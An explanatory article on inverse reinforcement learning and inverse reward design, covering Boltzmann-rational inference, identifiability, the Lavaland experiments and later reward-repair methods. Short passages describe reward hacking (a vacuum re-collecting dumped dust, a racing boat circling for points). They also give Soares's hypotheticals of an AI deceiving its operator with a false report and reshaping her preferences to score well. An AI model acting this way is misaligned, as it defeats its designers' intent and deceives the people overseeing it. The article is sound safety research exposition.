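# Inverse reward design and learning human preferences from behaviour: whom to observe and what to do with their actions

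## How a machine can infer what people want from what they do

A machine that learns preferences from behaviour works out what people want by watching what they do, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The best-known form of this approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which a survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) defines as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. IRL spares the builder from specifying a reward function by hand, that is, a rule that gives each situation or course of action a score for how good it is. A closely related method, inverse reward design (IRD), starts from the reward function that a designer wrote and treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted.

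Developers use these methods because good reward functions are hard to write. Chess is an easy case because a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of IRL and an older line of work in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg. Many people can scramble an egg, though, so a machine can watch them instead.

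### States, actions and policies

Most of this work describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the junction she has reached, and the actions might be the turns she can take there. The reward might subtract a point for every minute on the road and a few more for a dangerous crossing. A policy is a rule for which turn she takes at each junction, or how likely she is to take each one.

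An action's value includes more than its immediate reward, since a slow street may lead to a fast one. With γ for the discount factor, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, p gives their probabilities, and V(s′) is the most that the person can expect to collect from s′ onwards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the policy, or some record of it, and infers the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell gave three procedures for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Two of them require the entire policy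 of the demonstrator, the person whom the machine observes. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is all that an observer of real people has.

### Why not simply copy?

Imitation learning copies a person's behaviour without inferring a reward. It fits a policy to records of who did what in which state, and it doesn't need to assume that anybody chose well. This works as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. Suppose an ambulance driver always turns left at the church because the hospital is that way, and one day the road on the left is closed. The copied policy would still turn left, but a machine that had inferred the goal of reaching the hospital could plan another route.

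Rawat and Rust describe an example of this from Fu and colleagues (2018), who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" by two methods. One method matched the expert's pattern of states and actions, and the resulting ant failed completely once two of its legs stopped working. The other tried to separate the reward from the workings of the training environment, and the ant learned a new crawling gait with that reward.

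IRL also works at scale, at least when choices are simple and records are plentiful. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application.

### What one choice reveals

A perfectly rational driver would take the best turn every time, so a single odd turn would refute every hypothesis on which some other turn was better. Real people are noisier than that. IRL researchers therefore often assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses better options more often without always choosing the best:

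P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability that a person takes a given action is exp(β × value) for that action, divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1.

Economists derived the same formula differently. In their models, the person always takes the best option, but some of what she cares about is hidden, so her choices look random to an observer. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts give identical probabilities when the hidden factors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution). The difference still matters for learning a person's values, because an unusual choice can be a mistake under the first account but has a reason under the economists' account.

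Given a model of how people choose, a machine can use Bayes' rule to infer what they want from their actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this version of IRL. The machine assigns each candidate reward function a prior probability and multiplies it by how likely the observed actions would be under that function. It then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the observed actions.

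Say a person takes an apple and leaves a slice of cake. On the apple hypothesis, the apple is worth 1 to her and the cake 0. On the cake hypothesis it is the reverse. Both start at 50%, and β = 2. If the apple hypothesis is true, the chance of her taking the apple is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If the cake hypothesis is true, the chance is 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives the apple hypothesis

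(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88

so one choice moves it from 50% to about 88%. A second apple would take it to about 98%. If she took the cake the second time, the two choices would cancel and the posterior would return to 50%.

That 88% depends heavily on β, which somebody had to supply. With β = 0.5, the same apple raises the hypothesis's probability to only 62%, and with β = 5, to more than 99%. Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A demonstrator of unknown rationality is therefore a serious problem. The answer also depends on the list of hypotheses. Neither of the two covers a woman who loves cake and has diabetes, and a machine cannot infer a possibility missing from its list, however many apples she chooses.

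The same principle applies to a sequence of choices, but it takes more computation because the machine must solve the whole decision process again for each candidate reward. One way to organise the search is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The method describes each action by features, such as minutes, hills and tolls, and gives each feature a weight. The machine guesses the weights, computes the policy that a noisy chooser with those weights would follow, and compares the feature totals under that policy with the demonstrator's. If the real driver climbs fewer hills than the simulated one, the machine lowers the weight on hills. It repeats this process until the totals match. Of all the policies that match, the method picks the most random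 one, so that the machine assumes no more structure than the data require. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used an early version on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a demonstrator is perfectly rational, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits anything they do, because it makes every action equally good. But it doesn't explain why they chose one action over another. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. More observation of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell's 1998 abstract with the point that even perfect information about optimal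 behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

To break ties among the rewards that fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere and makes the problem quick to solve, but it is a convention, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's real preferences are so clear-cut. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so a method should not require them to beat the alternatives by a margin.

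Noise in a person's choices helps the machine infer what she wants. Under the Boltzmann model, a zero reward predicts that she will take the apple half the time, and taking it 88 times in 100 refutes that. The machine can also infer how much better she finds the apple from how often she takes it, because the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference in value. Her choices depend only on this difference, so adding 10 to the value of both foods would not change them. In an MDP with 10 states and 3 actions in each, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers (two per state, since the third probability follows from the others), which is too few to determine the 30 in the reward function.

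The missing numbers allow a whole family of disguises. Pick any number h for each state. Change the reward so that the person pays the h of the state she leaves and collects the discounted h of the state she enters:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Along any route, these additions and subtractions to the reward cancel one after another, leaving only the amount subtracted for the starting point, which is the same for every route. Her ranking of routes and her Boltzmann probabilities therefore stay the same. Researchers call this change potential-based reward shaping.

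An extreme member of the family sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Rawat and Rust warn about this reward because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. For the ambulance driver, it assigns a high reward to turning left at the church, without any reference to the hospital. If the hospital moved to the other side of town, she would still turn left under this reward, even though the true reward would now favour turning right. The payments cancelled only under the old transition probabilities. So an inferred reward carries over to new situations only if the machine has separated what the person wants from how her old surroundings worked. A car that learned its reward in city traffic could drive well there but fail in the countryside.

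Whether a machine needs to recover the expert's true reward function depends on how the result will be used. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is good enough for training a robot on one task in one setting, but it is a poor basis for learning values that a machine will apply somewhere new.

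### Assumptions that narrow the set

Economists usually start by assuming that the discount factor and the transition probabilities are known, and that the person's beliefs about consequences match the real probabilities. The researcher can then fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0. This leaves as many unknowns as independent facts about behaviour, so the remaining rewards can be calculated. Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for readers of serialised fiction, with quitting the story as the anchor. However, a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

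Fu and colleagues instead restricted the reward to depend only on the state. They proved that their method then recovers the reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic. People often care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up, so this restriction rarely holds in economic applications, and it seems no safer to assume in moral ones.

Observing the same person in a different environment is a better source of information. Cao and colleagues showed that the reward is identifiable up to a constant when the observer sees the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. For the ambulance driver, that means watching her again after the hospital has moved. The second observation replaces an assumption about her preferences. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) found that meeting the formal condition in earlier proofs is not sufficient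 with finite data, because the size of the difference between the environments limits how accurate the inferred reward can be.

Some predictions don't require a unique reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) identified classes of "what if" question for which every reward in the family leads to the same prediction. The answers to other questions depend on the reward, and Rawat and Rust (2026) conclude that nobody can uniquely recover either rewards or beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions about them.

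People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They could take the reward as given (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it), so they used the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances, and attributed the poor choices they found to distorted beliefs. In ordinary life, an observer knows neither the reward nor the beliefs.

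### From robots to human values

Ng and Russell had modest uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and building agents that behave well in a particular domain. The larger idea that a machine might learn human values as a whole developed among researchers worried about machines far more capable than people. Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, for example, appeared in the proceedings of a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence.

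In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for having machines learn human values. He argued that simple goals go wrong under powerful optimisation because they leave out most of what people care about. A machine built to maximise signs of human happiness, as its sensors recognise them, would do best by manufacturing animatronic dolls that smile. Banning the dolls would lead it to the next most efficient way of producing those signs. Programmers cannot write a formula for recognising cats, but they can train a system to do it, and Soares hoped that a machine could similarly learn values that programmers cannot write down.

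Soares's first version of the detour uses outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. Like all training data, these leave out cases nobody thought to include, such as smiling dolls labelled "worthless". He therefore looked to systems that model the operator and extract her preferences from the model. He counted IRL as an existing example but did not think it sufficient. Suppose the operator asks the machine to take a friend into hiding. It could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. If she trusts the report, she may prefer what she observes in that case, although the facts would horrify her. A reward defined over observations cannot account for those facts.

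In the same year, *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour, citing both Dewey and Soares. By then the proposal was clear enough to pursue, but anyone pursuing it had three decisions to make.

### Three decisions for the builder

Someone must choose whom to observe, and the candidates could include the system's designer, one user, everyone, a single cultural group or workers paid to give ratings. *Data for IRL*, a forum summary of a project from a Swiss summer research programme, contrasts a programmer in Silicon Valley with a farmer in India. A machine that learned from only one of them would serve the other badly. The same post notes that people share a great deal, such as an aversion to needless harm, so data about one person can inform guesses about another. Soares asked whether children, animals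 and future people count too. Most of them leave no usable record of choices, so a method that counts only the preferences of those it observes excludes them by default.

The builder must also decide how to interpret the actions. A walker who takes the long way round may enjoy the view, or may never have heard of the shortcut. An addict takes a drug that he wishes he did not want. A guest praises a bad dinner to be polite. *Data for IRL* uses the walker and the addict to show how a standard algorithm would attribute to people values they do not hold. One commenter on the post considered false beliefs and poor planning the central obstacles to the approach. More footage of the walker will not reveal why she took the long way unless the machine also has a model of what she knows.

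Once a machine has inferred a reward from someone's behaviour, it can reproduce the behaviour or act to satisfy the reward. It can also combine the rewards of several people, correct them against what those people would approve of on reflection, or keep learning while it acts, as in an assistance game, where a machine shares a person's reward function without knowing it. Soares identified a problem with the option that sounds safest, satisfying the inferred reward. If the machine scores outcomes by its operator's preferences and can change those preferences, then making her easier to please may score very well. Forbidding the machine to influence her would not work, because every question it asks to learn what she wants influences her a little.

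## Inverse reward design, which observes the designer

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name (IRD). The paper distinguishes the proxy reward, the reward function a designer writes down, from the true reward, which would express what she actually wants. A conventional robot treats the proxy as the true reward. Under IRD, the robot instead works out which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this proxy for the setting she had in mind.

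"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target and expects it to meet only grass and dirt. She trains it to recognise both and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. The robot is then used somewhere with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell explained that the robots meet lava because they are sent to all fifty US states, including Hawaii.

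The lava accident is a negative side effect, a harm that occurs because the designer left something out. Proxies also fail through reward hacking, where the robot earns reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can tip the dust out and collect it again. A boat in a racing game can score more by circling for points than by finishing the race.

People often fill in gaps like Alice's. If a friend says some of the apples are red, a listener assumes the rest are not, because otherwise the friend would have said all of them were. The listener interprets the words by considering what else the friend could have said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as the same kind of reasoning, applied to a reward function instead of a sentence.

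### Working back from the proxy

The method starts with a model of how designers choose proxies:

P(proxy | true reward, training setting) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces)

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, but the designer now chooses a proxy reward function instead of an apple or a turn. The value of a proxy is how well the robot would behave, by her true standards, if it followed that proxy in the training setting. The proxy's performance in other settings does not affect this value. The rationality parameter β measures how good she is at picking proxies that work in training.

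Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(true reward | proxy, training setting) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour) / Z

Z is the normalising constant, the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. It has a different value for each candidate true reward.

A small example shows why the machine can't leave Z out. Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a dirt route of six cells and a four-cell shortcut with two grass cells. Crossing any cell gives a reward of −1, and the two hypotheses differ only in whether Alice minds grass enough to subtract another 3 for each grass cell. The dirt route is worth −6 under both hypotheses, while the shortcut is worth −10 if she minds grass and −4 if she doesn't. Alice writes a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt route.

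Since the dirt route is worth −6 under both hypotheses, the exponential alone can't distinguish them. The evidence comes from comparing that route with the alternative she passed up. Suppose she had only two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and β = 1. If she minds the grass, the probability that she writes the dirt proxy is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.98. If she doesn't, it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. Observing the dirt proxy therefore raises the probability that she minds the grass from an assumed 50% to about 89%.

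With two proxies the sum is easy, but a real designer can set her weights to any of infinitely many values. To find how good each proxy is, the machine must also plan the behaviour it would produce. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable, because the machine cannot exactly calculate the probability of the evidence under even one hypothesis, let alone compare hypotheses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a sample of the proxies. The other sums instead over all the routes the robot could take through the training map, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. The robot uses the proxy to plan a route in the training setting and records the route's features, such as its length and the amount of grass. It then runs ordinary IRL as if β experts had each demonstrated that route. The more the builder trusts Alice's skill as a designer,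 the higher β is set. With β = 10, her reward function counts as ten demonstrations.

All of this depends on knowing the training setting. In IRD, the environment is the main clue to what the designer overlooked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) removes that clue by assuming that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward.

### Planning around the lava

The training map had no lava. Suppose the machine considers three possible lava weights, −10, 0 and +10, and initially gives each a probability of one third. No proxy could have sent the robot across lava during training, so each proxy is worth the same under all three weights. The exponential and Z are therefore also the same for all three, and each probability stays at one third. Even if Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0, that weight becomes no more probable, because any other number would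 have produced the same behaviour during training.

Now the robot must choose between a short route, which costs 2 and crosses one lava cell, and a detour that costs 6.

| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −12 | −2 | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the possible reward functions drives through the lava. Its uncertainty about lava makes no difference, because planning on the average of several reward functions is the same as planning with one average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case instead, so it takes the detour. It samples reward functions from the posterior, finds each route's lowest score under them, and picks the route for which that score is highest.

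This caution will seem odd to anyone who thinks a rational agent should maximise expected value. Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP that maximising the average reward could be right, since for all the robot knows, the lava could just as easily be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. He defended caution as a substitute for knowledge the model lacks. Builders know that surprises can be catastrophic, and a symmetrical prior over lava weights leaves that out. They could use an asymmetrical prior instead, but they would then have to specify how asymmetrical it should be.

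Worst-case planning also has a technical problem, which by his account made his first attempt fail completely. Behaviour can't reveal a constant added to every option, so the inference may return any of these reward functions with an arbitrary constant added or subtracted. Suppose it subtracts 100 from both routes in the middle column of the table, which leaves Alice's preferences unchanged. The worst case is now −102 for the short route and −106 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava.

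The solution is to make all the candidate reward functions agree on the value of some reference point. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it knows too little. If the reference is the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to behave similarly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the training average, probably because their test maps resembled their training maps. They expected the right choice to vary from case to case, so somebody still has to decide what the robot should do when it is unsure, which the proxy doesn't specify.

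They also compared two ways of applying the worst case. The robot can look for one reward function that makes a whole route look bad, or it can take the most pessimistic value separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and proved much more robust. In a limited sample of reward functions, it is easier to find one that is pessimistic about lava than one that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

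### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava at least once, and compared it with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

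In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had seen none and so had given it a meaningless weight. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors, which agreed about every cell in training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass, so a robot that relied on the first would head for the lava. The training maps could not show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious IRD robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The IRD robot touched lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions.

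Real robots rarely have sensors for terrain their designers didn't anticipate. In the latent-terrain conditions, the robot therefore received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different bell-shaped distribution for each kind of terrain. The simulated designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and did not consider lava. She turned those values into a proxy in one of two ways. With raw observations, she used 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains to fit a linear formula that predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. With classifier features, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached her values to the labels.

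The IRD robot still avoided lava when the proxy used raw observations. Many linear formulas fit the familiar terrain equally well, and some of them give lava a very low score, so a cautious robot stays away. Both robots did worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava and had to give each lava cell one of its existing labels, so on a map with several such cells there was a fair chance that it would label at least one of them a target. Such mistakes hurt the literal robot directly. The IRD robot had to explain the designer's behaviour with a linear formula over the 50 numbers, although a nonlinear classifier had shaped that behaviour. It had to find a formula that fitted at all and estimate how uncertain to be about it.

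The experiments show that the inference works in simple settings, but they are weak evidence that it works more widely. No human designer took part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method in a preliminary comparison that used the same side-effect and reward-hacking set-ups as the main test. Lava was always bad, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

### Asking the designer instead of avoiding the unknown

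A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem and expected the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose those questions. In its example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. After she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she is finished. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one while she was designing it. Standard IRD can't recover the missing penalty, because her finished proxy shows only that the $7 flight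 was the best on the list.

The active version gives her a choice between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. With one, the machine would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, so the machine learns that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparisons between inferior options provide information that her choice of the best option doesn't. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of five proxies can give only five different answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of the 120 possible rankings.

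The machine picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the true reward. It ranks questions lower if Alice would find them hard to answer, because her replies would be mostly noise. It can ask her to choose from a short list, or it can fix most of the weights and have her adjust one or two with a slider while she watches the behaviour change.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a flight-buying task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a 10 × 10 grid where the robot had to find hot objects and avoid cold ones. Even with randomly chosen questions, short lists led to better decisions in new environments than standard IRD after as few as five questions. Carefully chosen questions did better and often recovered the true reward completely. However, a program gave all the answers, and the inference used the program's exact reliability (β was 0.5 in both), which would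 be unknown for a real person like Alice.

Questions about the training environment still reveal nothing about lava if the environment has none, as Mindermann and colleagues admit, so the designer has to see an environment that contains some.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose new environments to the designer. After each proxy reward, the robot updates its posterior and searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one that would be most informative about the true reward. The designer looks at the behaviour her current reward produces there and revises the reward. She can also add a feature she had left out, and the robot then reprocesses all her earlier proxies with the longer feature list. Engineers already work this way when they rewrite a car's reward after a test turns up a bad case, but they may not find the bad case until the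 car is on the road.

He and Dragan tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were less useful than they looked, because earlier revisions had probably dealt with them already. In one environment the program proposed, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, rewards designed with the method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road. The program also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules on the checklist.

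The method can help with the lava problem only if the simulator can produce a lava field for the robot to show Alice. He and Dragan list the need for a realistic distribution of environments among the method's limitations, and warn that a robot may still fail in unexpected ways if its working conditions differ drastically from those in development. The method does shift some of the work of imagining situations from Alice to whoever builds the simulator, who can prepare for many kinds of robot at once.

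### When the true reward is not on the list

Like other Bayesian methods, IRD can fail if none of its candidate rewards is close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear reward functions, which are weighted sums of features. In their example, terrain is described by its red, green and blue colour values, and probably no weighted sum of the three would give sensible rewards to all of grass, dirt, lava and gold.

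Mindermann and colleagues made some progress here by letting the true reward depend on combinations of features, with hundreds of interaction terms, while asking the designer only about simple linear rewards. This worked because the machine learns from the behaviour that a reward produces, so the designer can work with simpler rewards than the machine does. When they instead ran the inference on the wrong assumption that the true reward was linear, the machine ended up with very little uncertainty about its conclusions and performed badly in new environments. This failure is particularly dangerous for a method that relies on caution, because the robot acts carefully or asks questions only when it is uncertain.

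Richer lists also take more computation to search, because all these methods require working out what behaviour each proxy would produce. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the computation by planning for a pool of proxies in advance, and He and Dragan used a simple car model that allowed fast planning. He and Dragan considered it an open question how to run the inference at all for robots that need a long course of reinforcement learning to find a good policy. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that he thought the Bayesian inference available in 2021 could not keep track of the kinds of uncertainty that would matter for very advanced systems.

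### When the designer is not nearly right

The observation model allows Alice to make mistakes, but her errors have no pattern, and she is more likely to write a good proxy than a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named accounting for systematic errors and running studies with real people as the next steps.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had real people design rewards. They thought designers struggle partly because one reward has to work in many environments at once, so a change that fixes behaviour in the kitchen can break it in the hallway. They let each person write a separate reward for every environment. The program then used IRD's observation model to treat each reward as evidence about a single true reward, and multiplied the probabilities together.

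Thirty people tried this on grid maps and sixty on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments, the divided method took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. In the grid study, IRD also improved the rewards that people had written for all the environments together, which is direct, though modest, evidence that the inference works on proxies written by people.

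The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it mostly vanished when each contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct path and asked them to write a reward that would produce it, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. That made the results comparable, but it removed the step in which a designer can overlook something, as Alice does with lava. The calculation also assumes that a designer's errors in one environment are independent of her errors in the next. If she always misjudges how close a robot arm should come to someone's face, she will make the same mistake in five environments, and the program will count it as five separate pieces of evidence.

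A proxy can also fail in the setting the designer wrote it for. A designer who wants smooth traffic might reward a high average speed, and the controlled cars could then block the on-ramps to keep slow cars off the motorway. IRD would draw the wrong inference from this proxy, because it assumes that the behaviour the proxy produces in training is roughly what the designer wanted.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) dropped that assumption. Its program keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. The program trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might be an older system or a simple rule of thumb. Where her preference conflicts with the proxy's scores, the program could raise the score of the behaviour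 she preferred or lower the score of the other. It favours lowering scores, since most known cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that rewards something too highly. It then retrains the policy and collects new comparisons.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch, and it needed far fewer comparisons. The comparisons again came from a simulated person. The method also lacks IRD's particular strength, a built-in caution about terrain that never appeared in training, because it corrects only behaviour that somebody has seen and disliked.

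Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, kept the worst-case planning and dropped the model of the designer. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that a reference policy visits, and they look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with that. They prove a minimum for how much a new policy improves on the reference policy by the true reward:

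improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's mix of situations departs from the reference policy's. The result is in standard deviations of the true reward.

Suppose r = 0.6 and a policy scores P = 2. If the policy departs only moderately from the old behaviour, with D = 5, the minimum is 1.2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so it must be a real improvement. If it gets the same score through very different behaviour, with D = 13, the minimum is 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2. The policy might still be better than the old one, but its proxy score no longer guarantees that.

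This policy avoids lava for much the same reason as the IRD robot. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward in places that the reference policy never goes, so in the worst case those places can be arbitrarily bad. The policy would also avoid a pot of gold in one of them. In five test environments the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that simply penalises departures from the reference policy. Its average return was also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations, which is more persuasive because the method was designed to maximise worst-case return. Builders still have to supply a value for r, much as users of IRD have to supply β, and they can't measure r directly without knowing the true reward.

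### Whose intention the method recovers

In all of this work, "true reward" means whatever the designer really wants, and the equations contain no term for what anyone else wants. IRD can account for Alice forgetting about lava, but not for park users' wish that the robot stay off the grass altogether, unless Alice cares about them and her proxy reflects that.

It may not even be clear who the designer is. Hadfield-Menell described on AXRP how a company might develop a robot that tidies living rooms. The company would fill a warehouse with mock homes, hire roboticists, give them a loose description of the job and have them adjust the reward until the robot behaved well. IRD would then infer what the roboticists were aiming for, which is their interpretation of what the managers wanted. The managers, too, would be guessing what customers want.

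Software now writes reward functions too. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built a system in which language models draft, run and evaluate reward functions from a written description of the task. They found that the average candidate fails, so the system has to generate many and keep the best. An observation model built for a nearly optimal designer doesn't fit the typical draft. It might fit the selected draft, but the evidence about human intentions would then lie mainly in the written description and the selection criterion.

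Even a single designer who knows exactly what she wants can have wishes that conflict with the user's. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell described a trade-off between the designer's control over a system and the system's responsiveness to its user. A system that defers to every user is open to misuse. He cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it, which a group of users set out to radicalise. But users have no protection from the designer if the system responds only to her.

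The method also assumes that the designer means well. If a company wants to maximize the hours people spend on its app, and its engineers write a flawed reward for this, IRD would help the app pursue the company's goal more faithfully. Hadfield-Menell raised a similar worry on AXRP about Facebook getting good at aligning its systems with itself while nobody aligns Facebook with the public. He called value alignment about as "dual use" as a technology could be, and tentatively suggested that developers might want methods that can align a system with a group but not with one person.

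## Observing one person who makes mistakes

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people's mistakes are random. But many are systematic, such as smoking every day while wishing to quit. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used this example to show that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about values. They proposed giving the machine an explicit account of how people make mistakes.

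### The walker and the doughnut shop

Their main example takes place in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A walker sets out on the shortest route to the café, but on the way she passes the farther doughnut branch and goes in. A rational walker would have gone to the closer branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

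Evans and colleagues explain her route with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away counts for only this fraction of its full value:

1 / (1 + k × d)

k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 versus $3.23). A person who discounts this way will therefore plan to wait for the $110, then change her mind on day 30. The constant discount factor of an ordinary MDP can't produce this reversal, because it treats a one-day delay the same way whenever it occurs.

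The walker's reversal works the same way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to her and a meal at the café is worth 10. At the start, the nearer doughnut branch is three steps away and counts for 4/4 = 1, while the café is six steps away and counts for 10/7, or about 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts for its full 4, while the café, two steps further on, counts for only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she chooses the doughnut.

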